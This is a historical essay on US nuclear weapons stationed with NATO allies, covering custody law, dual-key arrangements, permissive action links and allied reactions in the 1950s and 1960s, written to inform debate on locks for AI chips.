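# Why NATO allies accepted US-locked nuclear weapons, why France refused, and what this suggests about locks on AI chips

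## How American nuclear weapons in Europe were stationed, guarded and locked

From 1954 the United States stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries in Europe. The weapons remained American property, American troops guarded them, and only the US president could release them. Many were nevertheless meant for allied forces, whose pilots and missile crews trained to deliver them in a war. This arrangement, called nuclear sharing, still exists on a much smaller scale. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons, so that nobody could arm one without a code that the Americans held. Most of the host states (countries with another state's nuclear weapons on their territory) accepted these conditions, but France refused them on its own soil.

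Their reasons are relevant to whether states would accept advanced AI chips with chip locks. A chip lock is a mechanism that lets someone other than the user restrict or stop the chip.

### The alliance and its stockpile

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) dates from 1949, when the United States, Canada and ten European states promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Extended deterrence, a nuclear state's commitment to use its weapons if necessary to defend an ally, backed this promise. The Europeans relied heavily on it because their armies were weak. General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to become NATO's top commander in Europe, told a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear matters, that the Soviet army could have walked to the English Channel in NATO's first days. Even in 1962, NATO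 had only a little over 26 divisions in its central sector, and he thought it needed at least about 30.

According to the Pentagon's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the Eisenhower administration decided in late 1954 to make nuclear weapons available to NATO forces to compensate for the troops the allies had failed to raise. NATO strategy soon required the alliance's commander to count on tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on and around the battlefield, from the start of a war. In December 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched its first satellites, the NATO heads of government met in Paris and agreed to set up the NATO atomic stockpile, a store of American warheads in Europe for US and allied forces to use in war.

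Under this plan the United States supplied the warheads and the troops who guarded and serviced them. The host provided the storage sites, housed the Americans and protected the sites from outside attack. The allied force had its own aircraft, guns or missiles, often American-made. Before a warhead could go to an allied unit, the two governments needed a stockpile agreement covering storage, costs and custody, and an agreement for cooperation that let them share secret weapons data. Their armed services then settled the technical details. The US president also had to approve every "dispersal", the official word for sending weapons to the field.

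The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe peaked at about 7,300 in 1971, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group. The group estimated that about 100 remained in five countries in 2021. Dates for individual countries are harder to establish because censors blacked out most country names in the released Pentagon history, but diplomatic papers provide some of the missing details. In February 1961, Kohler, the head of the State Department's European bureau, listed which allies had concluded agreements and which were still negotiating in *Executive Branch Position on Further Negotiation of Pending Atomic Cooperation*.

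| Host state | Dated steps toward hosting | Host in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Oral arrangement for storage sites, 1947; agreement on Thor missiles, February 1958 | No |
| West Germany | US presidential authority to send weapons, by 1955; cooperation agreement, 1959 | Yes |
| Turkey | Cooperation agreement, 1959 | Yes |
| Greece | Cooperation agreement, 1959 | No |
| Netherlands | Cooperation agreement, 1959 | Yes |
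| Italy | Informal arrangements for weapons of US forces, before 1961; stockpile agreement, January 1962 | Yes |
| Belgium | Talks on a cooperation agreement, from December 1960 | Yes |

Written agreements often came after the weapons. Two air force chiefs agreed on Britain's first storage sites in conversation, and Churchill later gave his approval orally too. In Italy, Kohler wanted a stockpile agreement partly to regularise weapons already there.

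### What American law required

Custody of a nuclear weapon means legal and physical possession of it, while control means the practical power to decide whether anyone uses it or to stop its use. A guard can have custody of a bomb without much control over it, a possibility that worried Congress for years.

American law strictly limited who could possess atomic weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave them all to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, on the principle that civilians under the president should control so destructive a force. The armed services gained custody of the weapons at overseas sites during the 1950s, but Section 92 of the revised Act of 1954 still prohibited any person, including foreign governments, from possessing an American atomic weapon. In 1958 Congress loosened the Act so that certain allies could receive more weapons information and some non-nuclear parts.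 Critics feared that even this would help a fourth country, and then others, to acquire the bomb. The administration's witnesses assured Congress that no complete weapon or nuclear component would leave American custody, and Congress kept the right to veto any cooperation agreement within sixty days.

The word "custody" does not appear in the Act. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles seems to have introduced it when he offered the stockpile to the allies in December 1957, and NATO's military headquarters then defined it. Under that definition, the Americans had custody if unauthorized access to a weapon, or to information about it, would take an act of force, though nobody specified how much force.

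The agreements with the hosts were vaguer still. A State Department paper of February 1961 quotes a typical clause from the agreement with West Germany, which makes custody "the responsibility of the United States" and leaves the method open. The agreements also did not commit Washington to hand over the weapons at any particular time. They provided only that allied forces would use them under NATO procedures once the proper authority had released them. (The Nuclear Planning Group, a standing forum where allies could discuss such procedures, came later in the 1960s.) The diplomats who negotiated the agreements did not know what happened at the sites. The Pentagon sent them the technical arrangements only on 30 January 1961, after the United States had assured the Soviet Union that it kept "exclusive custody" of the stockpile.

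### Two keys, and a guard beside the aircraft

How the Americans kept custody depended on how fast a weapon had to be ready. Short-range rockets such as the Honest John did not have to be ready immediately, so their warheads stayed in storage in peacetime. Only an American commander could order troops to attach the warheads to the rockets. Even then, the American custodian kept the arming plug, without which the warhead could not detonate, and inserted it only after he had received and authenticated the order to fire.

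The Thor and Jupiter missiles had a much longer range and left no time for this. Their warheads sat on the missiles, and the Pentagon judged that removing a vital part for safekeeping would delay a launch too long and might make the system less safe. It relied instead on a dual-key arrangement, under which host and owner must both act before a weapon can be fired, so that each can veto its use. For a Thor in Britain the launch went roughly like this:

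1. The British and American governments decide jointly to fire, as their agreement of February 1958 requires.
2. The British crew receives its order from British commanders, and the American custodian receives his from American ones.
3. The crew raises the missile and fills it with fuel. Several steps of the countdown need the American detachment's knowledge and participation.
4. A British officer and the American custodian each insert a key in the launch control panel. With one key missing, the missile does not launch.

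Either side could therefore prevent a launch by doing nothing, and neither could launch alone unless it seized the other's key. The Pentagon's lawyers conceded that two keys amounted to joint control of the missile, but held that the American's power to stop the launch still gave the United States full possession of the warhead. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) later said that American custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

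In January 1960 General Lauris Norstad, who headed NATO's integrated command (the standing military structure that assigns national forces to allied commanders), put allied strike squadrons on Quick Reaction Alert. Each squadron he considered capable kept two aircraft, typically F-84F or F-100 fighter-bombers, ready to take off within fifteen minutes, and he could authorise crews to load them with complete nuclear bombs. By 1962 squadrons usually kept four aircraft on alert. The ally provided the aircraft, the pilot and often the airfield. An American custodian had to keep the bomb under his control, and no aircraft could fly with a bomb until it was released for use.

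Norstad had two roles in releasing the weapons. As NATO commander, he would receive the authority to use them. As commander of US forces in Europe, he would then have the American custodians hand the bombs to the squadrons. The custodian's role ended when the pilot took off. Until then, little more than the American on the tarmac and the rules both men were under kept an allied pilot from having a usable weapon.

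### "The fiction of possession"

Officials and legislators in Washington openly disagreed about whether this satisfied the law. Representative Chet Holifield, a leading member of the Joint Committee, conceded in February 1960 that a guarded bomb on a parked aircraft was about as much in American custody as one in a guarded bunker. But he said there was no doubt about the position "after the wheels are up", because the president had no constitutional authority to give up possession before an attack. Senator Clinton Anderson, then the committee's chairman, was stricter. He thought that loading an American bomb on an allied aircraft already meant joint custody, and that the administration needed a new law. The State and Defense Departments disagreed with both men. They argued that the arrangement was meant to let allies use the weapons in time, so allied forces had to be about as ready as American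 ones.

Late in 1960 Holifield led a subcommittee around fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries. Its report, which reached the new Kennedy administration in February 1961, called American custody of the weapons "fictional" for several reasons. Complete weapons were now mounted on allied aircraft and missiles, although the Eisenhower administration had testified in 1958 that the nuclear parts would stay separate from the delivery vehicles. Officials had arranged this through secret executive and military agreements that bypassed congressional review. Norstad's alert had also been running for months before the committee heard of it.

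The committee's report laid out possible remedies ranging from full American possession to the outright transfer of weapons to individual allies. It asked the government to choose one openly and change the law if necessary, but did not insist on a return to the old rules.

Holifield raised the point again with Lemnitzer in the September 1962 session. "The fiction of possession exists", he told the general, but in some cases actual possession had passed to the host, and for practical purposes the Americans had "just a token custody". He said this was not true everywhere and acknowledged that a recent inspection had found security much improved. His worry was partly constitutional, since most of Congress believed that the executive was obeying a law it was in fact avoiding. He also worried that a host government might be unstable or infiltrated by communists, or that there might be "a Colonel's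 Revolt".

The administration seems to have been right on the narrow legal question, if one accepts its definition of custody, because overpowering a single guard is an act of force. But the United States could meet that definition and still have almost no control over a weapon once someone was prepared to use violence.

### What a coded lock does

The same tour led the physicist Harold Agnew, a consultant to the committee, to suggest a remedy, an electronic device whose master control would stay with Americans. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took the idea to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose laboratories had already been working on locks on a small scale and could supply a prototype quickly. The result was the permissive action link, or PAL, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code.

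Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described the available equipment in a memorandum of 29 May 1962, which is attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Most bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened on a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take one would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The arming plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and eight-inch artillery shells, would go into safes that could destroy their contents. No hardware existed yet for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile that troops might carry far forward.

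Wiesner was precise about what such a lock could achieve. He named four possible aims, each technically harder than the last:

- to guard against a single deranged person
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- to stop unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle
- to make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it by force

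He expected the locks to add "probably decisive" protection on the first aim, and left the second aside as outside his review. On the third, he claimed only that the locks would deter soldiers who held the weapons, not that they would stop them. The locks could not achieve the fourth, because someone with a stolen weapon and enough time might work around them. Preventing that would take a mechanism that destroyed the weapon when anyone tampered with it. So the first PALs would delay a host government that decided to keep the warheads, but would not necessarily stop it. Codes later grew from four digits to as many as twelve, and the newest locks disable the weapon after repeated wrong entries.

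There are other things a PAL does not do. It cannot make anyone fire a weapon, and it gives the host no veto. An ally's veto lay in its ownership of the aircraft or missile and in its half of a dual-key arrangement. Once the code is in, the lock also has no further say over where the bomb falls. And its strictness depends on who holds the code. Any level of command could hold it, up to a distant headquarters or down to the American custodian at the site, in which case, as Wiesner pointed out, the weapon would be as ready as before. (It would also be back to depending on one man.)

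Lemnitzer worried about the opposite extreme, that American troops might be unable to fire their weapons if headquarters kept the codes and a nuclear explosion cut communications. "We can be disarmed in effect", he told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He had some grounds for this fear, since the committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. Wiesner answered that any system able to send an order to fire could send the code with it. That is true, but it still leaves troops dependent on working communications to unlock the weapons.

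### Kennedy's choice in June 1962

On 20 May 1961 Kennedy stopped new dispersals of nuclear weapons for allied forces but let those for American forces continue. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, kept the allied dispersals stopped until plans for the locks were under way. In April 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum (NSAM) 143, he approved more weapons for allied forces and ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to develop the locks as fast as it could.

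The remaining question was which weapons should have locks. Wiesner asked whether to put them on all the dispersed weapons or only on the most dangerous ones, with long range, high yield and quick reaction; whether to include weapons for American forces or only those for allies; and whether to treat weapons in Britain like those on the Continent. He combined the answers into five programmes and estimated when the work could be finished.

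| Option | Weapons to be locked | Completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces, British systems in Britain included | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | Option III plus US forces' NATO weapons, except those in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
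| V | Option IV plus US weapons in Britain and on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | about $23 million |

Even the largest programme was cheap by military standards, and Wiesner concluded that cost and technology need not decide the matter. Kennedy chose Option V. On 6 June 1962 he signed NSAM 160, which committed the government to buy locks for all present and future nuclear weapons in NATO commands, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". He also told the secretary of defense to consult the secretary of state about the political problems of keeping weapons for U.S. and non-U.S. forces in the same places, and ordered urgent research into better devices.

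The order does not give a reason for including American forces, but the Joint Committee's dealings with the administration suggest one. White House, State and Defense officials had been pressing a principle of uniformity, under which the United States would not openly apply different nuclear rules to different allies, or to itself. They had recently decided against giving allied alert squadrons one type of two-stage weapon, and had then withdrawn it from American alert units as well. Holifield's committee thought this misguided. It had asked for locks to prevent sabotage and seizure, and saw no need for them on American ships where no foreigner could reach the weapons. Lemnitzer agreed. They had a point on purely military grounds, although Wiesner's third aim covered American soldiers too. Locking American weapons as well had a political advantage, because an ally could hardly call the lock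 a sign of distrust when American bombs at the next airfield had the same one.

### Agreement came before the locks

Most hosts had agreed to American weapons before there were working locks to put on them, apart from some trial combination locks in 1959. In the 1950s they asked few questions. The National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I* finds that the governments in Bonn and Rome did not object to storage or even ask when or how the Americans might use the weapons. Rome later wanted a say in the use of any nuclear weapon on Italian territory, and it concluded a "consent" agreement alongside its stockpile agreement, still five months before NSAM 160. The American Embassy, Rome's *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* reported both agreements to Washington.

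The hosts' original decision was about American custody. PALs came later, on weapons that were already in place and under American guard, so the reasons allies accepted custody do not automatically explain why they accepted PALs.

- **1947–49:** British and American air force commanders arrange storage in Britain, without a formal treaty.
- **By 1955:** Eisenhower authorises the dispersal of weapons to West Germany.
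- **December 1957:** NATO's heads of government agree to the atomic stockpile.
- **February 1958:** Britain accepts Thor missiles under joint decision; the warheads arrive in October.
- **1959:** West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey have cooperation agreements.
- **January 1960:** Norstad orders the alert that puts complete American weapons on allied aircraft.
- **December 1960:** Holifield's subcommittee returns from Europe and recommends coded locks.
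- **13 January 1962:** Italy concludes its stockpile and "consent" agreements.
- **6 June 1962:** Kennedy signs NSAM 160.
- **August 1964:** Wiesner's estimated completion date for the locks.
- **July 1976:** A presidential order on deployments still has to specify that all American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe will have PALs.

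## The case that allies accepted in return for protection and access to weapons

The simplest explanation of why most hosts left the warheads in American hands is that they got protection and access to nuclear weapons in return, and valued these more than control. The American weapons and the soldiers guarding them were visible evidence, on the host's own territory, of the American promise to defend it. In a war, the host's own pilots and gunners would have nuclear weapons to use once an American president released them.

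If allies accepted US locks in return for protection and access to weapons, Washington did not have to force anyone. In a dissertation on the allies whose aircraft can carry American nuclear bombs, Bell (2022) argues that each government makes its own sovereign decision, weighing the threat it faces, its alignment and its status against the extra cost and the opposition at home. He makes an exception for Germany, arguing that its size, wealth and central position make its participation less of a free choice. That exception is awkward for his argument because West Germany was the most important host.

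### Bonn and Rome agree to storage

The West German and Italian governments accepted US nuclear weapons without question in the 1950s, when fear of Soviet military power was at its height. The National Security Archive calls both governments "remarkably compliant". They may have asked nothing because they trusted the United States, or because they preferred not to know.

The Italian case is the better documented of the two. On 27 September 1961 Reinhardt, the American ambassador in Rome, reminded the State Department how easy the Italians had been to deal with (U.S. State Department 1961). They had let weapons in under informal arrangements. They had tolerated nuclear weapons at the Aviano air base without giving even informal approval, and neither ministers nor officers had ever asked whether the Americans had brought weapons in, or how many. When the Americans had recently received permission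 to return a squadron to Aviano, no Italian official had brought up its nuclear armament.

By then, though, Italy had begun asking for consultation on the number of weapons in the country and a separate agreement on consent to their use. The American negotiators answered that Italian officers already took part in NATO planning, and that consultation on numbers would constrain the NATO commander. Reinhardt reported that neither argument had convinced the Italians, and that the refusal had made them suspect the United States planned to store more weapons in Italy than the country's own defence required. He recommended telling them at least the order of magnitude of the stockpile, partly because a suspicious Italy could keep it small anyway by limiting the storage space.

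That suspicion fits the protection argument well. Italy objected to the idea of housing weapons for somebody else's benefit, not to American custody, as one would expect of a government that had accepted them for its own defence. The agreement that followed partly addressed this worry. Its text, published by the National Security Archive, provides for a stockpile that serves forces assigned to NATO, at locations that need Italian agreement.

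### Why American custody could reassure a host

A nuclear weapon that an ally cannot fire can still reassure it by making it harder for its protector to hesitate in a war. Hesitation is an ally's main worry about extended deterrence, since using nuclear weapons invites retaliation against the protector's own cities. If the weapons are stored in the ally's country under American guard, an invader would reach them early, American soldiers would be among the first to die, and Washington would have to decide quickly whether to use the weapons or lose them. The host would also probably notice if the Americans tried to remove them beforehand. Much of this works only because the guards and the weapons are American. If the host controlled the warheads itself, the United States could more easily stay out of the war.

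Franz Josef Strauss, the West German defence minister, came close to making this argument. In March 1960 he told foreign journalists in Bonn that his government would not favour moving some warheads from American to NATO control. He said that the defence of Europe rested on the American guarantee for the foreseeable future, and that "we want to create no grounds for mistrust of that guarantee". The remark appears in *Evidence of Satisfaction or Dissatisfaction in European NATO Countries* (Hughes 1963), a State Department intelligence survey that is the best single source for what the hosts' leaders said. At least in 1960, Strauss saw American custody as part of what West Germany gained from the arrangement, and hardly as a concession.

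Chancellor Konrad Adenauer was similarly relaxed in April 1961. When a reporter asked who should control the alliance's nuclear weapons, he replied that he "would not attach too much importance to it". He cared that the weapons should be available to the alliance and that the allies could be sure of their use if necessary.

A year later, in an article of April 1962, Strauss accepted the American president's right of decision. But he wanted each European ally to know what nuclear capacity was on its territory and to have a guarantee that the United States would not withdraw or reduce the warheads without that ally's knowledge and approval. This is strong evidence for the protection argument, because a government that merely put up with the weapons would have had little reason to ask for a right to keep them.

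The U.S. State Department's *Policy Directive*, which Kennedy approved in April 1961, recommended that the president publicly promise to keep an effective nuclear force in the European area and not to withdraw weapons without adequate replacement. It also recommended announcing that American divisions would stay. It required an American veto over any use of nuclear weapons by other powers' forces in Europe. It allowed for a European veto over the weapons stationed there, as long as most American nuclear power remained free of one. A host country could therefore have the weapons on its soil, and perhaps a right to block their use, but it could not use them without American consent.

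Smaller allies also cared more about the American commitment to defend them than about control of the weapons. In March 1962 the Belgian representative to NATO, André De Staercke, suggested a nuclear force belonging to the whole alliance, and the first advantage he claimed was that it would anchor the United States permanently in Europe. In 1963 the Greek prime minister, Konstantinos Karamanlis, proposed that the Americans simply state that their nuclear power stood behind all NATO territory. He wanted the allies to decide on nuclear use by majority vote only if the Americans could not say this. He thought the question of control was theoretical, since in practice one country would decide, and the Greeks found that acceptable.

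### A nuclear role for allied forces

Strauss stated the other half of the bargain most clearly in an interview that *Newsweek* published in February 1961. Asked whether his government would like nuclear weapons of its own, he answered "absolutely no". He distinguished warheads from the means of delivering them. West Germany should have its own means of delivery, he said, but it was "absolutely satisfied with nuclear warheads being under U.S. custody", with either NATO or the American president releasing them. In a broadcast that July, he said that West Germany had a NATO commitment to maintain a tactical nuclear capability and had never applied for national control of the warheads.

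The division suited both sides. The ally got modern aircraft, a serious mission and a place in the war plan, while the United States kept the nuclear weapons. In the September 1962 hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a congressman asked General Lemnitzer whether NATO already had a nuclear force. Lemnitzer said that in a sense it did, because the allies had the capability and the Americans had the weapons.

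By 1962, the non-American forces committed to NATO's European command included 17 strike squadrons with 311 aircraft, as well as artillery and Honest John rockets (Lemnitzer, 1962, *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*). The same briefing shows why nuclear weapons seemed so valuable to these forces. Of some 23 divisions in central Europe that were supposed to be ready on the first day of a war, a recent study had rated only seven good or excellent for conventional fighting.

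American officials had come to believe that they owed allies access to warheads. On 1 May 1962 Bundy and Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, explained to senior members of the Joint Committee why Kennedy was sending warheads to allied forces again. According to the National Security Archive's *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), both men agreed with the committee's old complaint that selling an ally a delivery system amounted to a commitment to supply its warheads. Gilpatric conceded that this was the wrong order, but the United States had made the commitments and had to honour them. The plan was to send about 1,000 warheads, with 125 for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and the rest for air defence. This would raise the total for allied forces from about 500 to roughly 1,580 by July.

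West Germany was the hardest ally to refuse. Gilpatric said that one could not ask the Germans to build up to twelve divisions and hold a large part of the front without giving them the same weapons as the allies on either side of them. Senator Henry Jackson asked why the Europeans could not use conventional weapons on their strike aircraft and leave nuclear strikes to the Americans. Gilpatric replied that the United States had encouraged the Europeans to produce the F-104G fighter together and could not now ask them to use it only for conventional strikes. Bundy added that if Washington went back on its commitments, the Europeans might well doubt that it would defend Europe at all. He evidently thought that they judged the American promise of protection partly by their access to the weapons.

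Holifield asked whether the administration would at least demand larger conventional forces in return for the warheads, and Gilpatric said it could not expect that. By 1962, then, the Americans had promised too much to trade access for anything new. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) quotes Gilpatric's advice to Kennedy that March, which similarly warned that withholding the warheads would be extremely disruptive to the alliance.

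Not every nuclear role planned for the allies met a real demand. In May 1961 the State and Defense Departments reviewed the delivery systems on NATO's lists to see which they could cancel without serious political damage. They looked for systems that the ally had never requested, or for which it was unwilling to accept nuclear components. The allies' access was also fairly limited. Kennedy withheld the higher-yield two-stage weapons, and the dispersal of May 1962 excluded Turkish strike aircraft. The Joint Committee's inspectors had found in 1960 that allied crews received little or no classified design data about the weapons they trained to deliver, even where an agreement permitted it.

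### How satisfied the hosts were in 1963

By 1963 the Kennedy administration was promoting a multilateral force (MLF), a fleet of nuclear missiles that several allies would own and operate together. Ambassador Livingston Merchant, whose job was to win support for it, asked the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research what the non-nuclear allies thought. The bureau replied on 5 June 1963 with research memorandum REU-44, issued under the name of Thomas L. Hughes.

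Hughes asked only whether West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Greece and Turkey were relatively satisfied or dissatisfied with having no share in the ownership or control of the alliance's nuclear weapons, which the United States and Britain then monopolised. He left out France, which was determined to have its own weapons, and Norway and Denmark, which wanted no share of any kind. He also did not study Iceland, Luxembourg or Portugal. His evidence consisted entirely of public and private statements by responsible leaders, arranged by country and date.

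| Country | Finding | What the finding rests on |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Becoming dissatisfied, though it disclaimed any wish for national weapons | Many statements from 1960 to 1963, which follow no consistent line |
| Italy | No dissatisfaction expressed | A few statements, and an unexplained Italian proposal for majority decisions |
| Belgium | No dissatisfaction expressed | Statements by the foreign and defence ministers and the NATO representative |
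| Netherlands | Satisfied, with one minor exception | Ministers, officials, an admiral and a parliamentary debate |
| Greece | Satisfied, with qualifications | One conversation with Karamanlis |
| Turkey | No known position | No statement found |

The Dutch supported American control most emphatically. Their defence minister, Visser, told parliament in January 1963 that the government had absolute confidence in the American promise to defend allied territory and no objection to an American nuclear monopoly. Foreign Minister Joseph Luns told Merchant in April that he was on the whole satisfied to have the American finger on the trigger. Only a Catholic Party spokesman disagreed, saying that Europe should gain more say as it became more united, and he soon backed away from some of his remarks. Belgium's defence minister was quite prepared to let the United States provide his country's nuclear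 defence.

Several of these governments still supported the MLF, or were willing to. Hughes concluded that they had other reasons. Some thought their neighbours were unhappy and that this would weaken the alliance, some wanted to please Washington, and others hoped to prevent national nuclear forces, especially a German one. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, told the Americans in May 1963 that outside an MLF the Germans would get nuclear weapons one way or another, and could have them in two or three years with French help. He said Belgium itself was content with American control.

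Spaak's remark suggests a motive beyond protection and access to weapons. American custody also appealed to Belgium and the Netherlands because it applied to the Germans too. A small host might willingly accept a restriction on itself if it also kept a larger neighbour from having the bomb.

The Italian evidence is less clear than the table suggests. After Kennedy offered to commit Polaris submarines to NATO, the Italian embassy in Washington informally proposed that the countries with nuclear responsibilities decide by majority whether to use strategic weapons, provided the United States was in the majority. Even the Italian diplomat who presented the idea was unsure whether it covered tactical weapons. In February 1963 Alessandrini, Italy's representative at NATO, told the Americans that even a distant prospect of easing their monopoly would help make the MLF acceptable. He may have been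 advising them on how to sell the MLF, but his remark suggests that Italy was not completely content with the American monopoly.

West Germany was the clearest problem for the argument, and Strauss's statements show the mood changing. In November 1961, nine months after the *Newsweek* interview, he told an audience at Georgetown University that countries outside the nuclear club were practically defenceless without the deterrent at their disposal. He accepted that there were good reasons not to let more countries control nuclear weapons, and proposed guarantees and NATO institutions that would make the others feel like partners. In December he told German television that NATO should not have first-class and second-class members, and that a country under threat deserved more of a voice. Yet he again disavowed any wish for Germany to own nuclear weapons, and still recognised that nobody could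 use the weapons without the American president. He seems to have remained satisfied with the custody arrangements that year, but he no longer accepted having so little say over the rules of use. By January 1963 Adenauer too was demanding a voice.

Hughes cautioned that his collection could prove only so much, because discussion of the subject within the alliance was imprecise and conceptually muddled. A leader who asked for a share in control might want only a voice in strategy, or might think control was the only way to get one. Someone who asked for a share in ownership might actually want control. Even positions that had seemed clear tended to change when an actual case arose.

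Many of the statements were also made to American officials by governments that depended on American protection and had good reason to sound reassuring. Some reached Hughes through newspapers or unevaluated intelligence reports, and the finding for Greece depends on what one man said in one conversation. But Spaak and the Dutch ministers said much the same to their own parties and parliaments, where praising an American monopoly carried some political risk. The memorandum also found that most of the governments Merchant was trying to persuade felt no need for what he was proposing, which would have been unwelcome to him. The finding that allies were satisfied is probably right for the Netherlands and Belgium and plausible for Greece and Italy. There is no finding for Turkey.

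### What the locks took away

None of this concerned permissive action links, the coded locks on the warheads. The hosts had agreed that only the American president could release a warhead. The locks only enforced that rule, so officially they took no authority away from the hosts.

In practice, the locks took away an allied crew's opportunity to use the weapons without American permission. Before the locks, little more than an American guard stood between an allied crew and a complete bomb. The Joint Committee's study, in a summary published by the National Security Archive, called this arrangement joint possession and control. A government that doubted whether Washington would act in time could believe that its own men could act as a last resort. Nobody had promised the hosts this option, and these American papers record no allied plan to use it, though they record plenty of American worry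 that someone might.

In August 1961, as the Berlin crisis worsened, Kennedy asked for urgent work on controlling the nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. A task force under General Earle Partridge found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate, but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons meant for allied forces, according to a National Security Archive text that OpEdNews reprinted. One purpose of the locks, as quoted by the National Security Archive, was to prevent "an ally seizing a weapon".

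In July 1961, John Pender, a lawyer at the State Department, reviewed an early Pentagon proposal for such locks. He pointed out that a lock could not stop anyone from seizing a weapon and so might not settle the legal dispute over custody. But he thought it would "probably remove the primary motive for seizure", because whoever took the weapon could not fire it. His argument is convincing for a crisis that lasts hours or days, but less so for a government with capable engineers and several months to defeat the lock. Wiesner admitted that the first locks offered no assurance against such a government.

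The loss would have mattered most in the situation that worried Adenauer. Shortly before a trip to Washington in November 1961, he reportedly argued that NATO should be able to order the use of nuclear weapons without prior authorisation from the American president, because everyone's fate might depend on a decision within the hour and the president might be out of reach. With unlocked weapons, such an order might have worked without the president if the custodians cooperated or the crews forced their way past them. Once the weapons had locks, somebody holding the codes had to cooperate as well. The locks therefore mattered little to a host that trusted the Americans to act, but much more to one that, like West Germany, had begun to doubt that they would.

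The locks probably also helped the allies get more weapons, since Kennedy ordered the locks in the same memorandum that ended his halt on dispersals to allied forces. Gilpatric told the Joint Committee that the new warheads would go out before the locks were ready, and that locks would be fitted as they became available, starting with the Jupiter missiles. If the prospect of locks made Kennedy willing to resume dispersals, the hosts gained weapons they had been counting on and lost only the option of using them without US permission, which they had no right to do. Many hosts might have thought this a good trade, though nobody offered it to them as one.

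### Whether the allies had a say in the locks

There is little sign that anyone consulted the allies about the locks. The June 1962 White House order required the Pentagon to consult the State Department about political problems, but it did not require either to consult the allies. Officials at the May briefing thought it quite undesirable to publish details of American custody over alert aircraft until the locks had made that custody more effective. This was prudent, since the details would have revealed how weak the existing arrangement was, but it also left European parliaments with little to debate.

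Allied governments may have learned more in private. Lemnitzer reported to Bundy that by September 1962 the Joint Chiefs had sent the Pentagon an installation schedule and were preparing presentations by senior American officers to the North Atlantic Council and to selected officials in the main allied capitals. It is unclear whether these talks covered the locks and, if they did, what the listeners said.

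These American papers don't record how any host government reacted to the locks. Hughes compiled his survey a year after Kennedy's order, and none of the statements in it mentions them. That omission is weak evidence of what the hosts thought, because Merchant had asked about ownership and control in general, and an air force that disliked the new devices would have been more likely to complain to NATO headquarters or its own ministry than to an American ambassador. German, Italian or Dutch archives may well contain objections. But a Belgian or Dutch minister also had good reason to welcome a lock on German warheads. The hosts plainly consented to the weapons, but about the locks it is safe to say only that they went on hosting the weapons afterwards.

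Kennedy's decision to lock American weapons too may have made the locks easier for allies to accept. Locking only the allies' weapons would have marked them as second-class members of NATO, a status Strauss had complained about only a few months earlier. But Bundy conceded to the Joint Committee in May that equal treatment was not an absolute principle.

Kennedy's decision in June treated American and allied forces equally only in their equipment. A German squadron with the same lock on the same type of bomb as an American squadron had to wait for a code from a foreign government rather than its own.

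## The case that allies accepted in return for influence

Strauss's complaint about second-class members suggests that allies may also have accepted American nuclear weapons because hosting them raised an ally's standing in NATO and gave it a say in nuclear policy. Politicians often failed to distinguish three meanings of "a say". A veto lets an ally stop a weapon from being used. A right to be consulted obliges the nuclear power to hear the ally's view first, but leaves the decision with the nuclear power. A share in planning lets the ally help write the plans and rules in peacetime.

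### Italy's "strongest political card"

The best evidence that a host country wanted status comes from Italy. Drawing on Italian foreign ministry papers, Nuti (2011) argues in *Italy's Nuclear Choices* that Italy's nuclear policy was an attempt to regain parity with the other European powers after the Second World War. As early as 1953, the diplomat Massimo Magistrati predicted that only countries with access to nuclear weapons would make the alliance's crucial decisions.

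In November 1958, after Italy had agreed to take American Jupiter missiles, the Italian ambassador Alessandrini wrote home from NATO that Italy was for the moment closer to the nuclear club than France, because it would have warheads on its territory even though it did not make them. He thought this was a strong argument for giving Italy a larger role in alliance policy, and against de Gaulle's recent proposal for a three-power directorate, which would have left Italy out. A month later another ambassador, Rossi Longhi, called the missiles "the strongest political card Italy has in its hands today".

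These men were writing to their own government and had no ally to reassure, so their letters are better evidence of motive than most public statements. The letters also help explain why the Italian government asked so little about when the Americans might use the weapons and bargained over other things instead. In 1955 it tried to make the United States pay for housing the American troops who would bring nuclear rockets to northern Italy, and to get NATO's support for strengthening Italian forces. It later persuaded the United States to pay much of the cost of the Jupiters.

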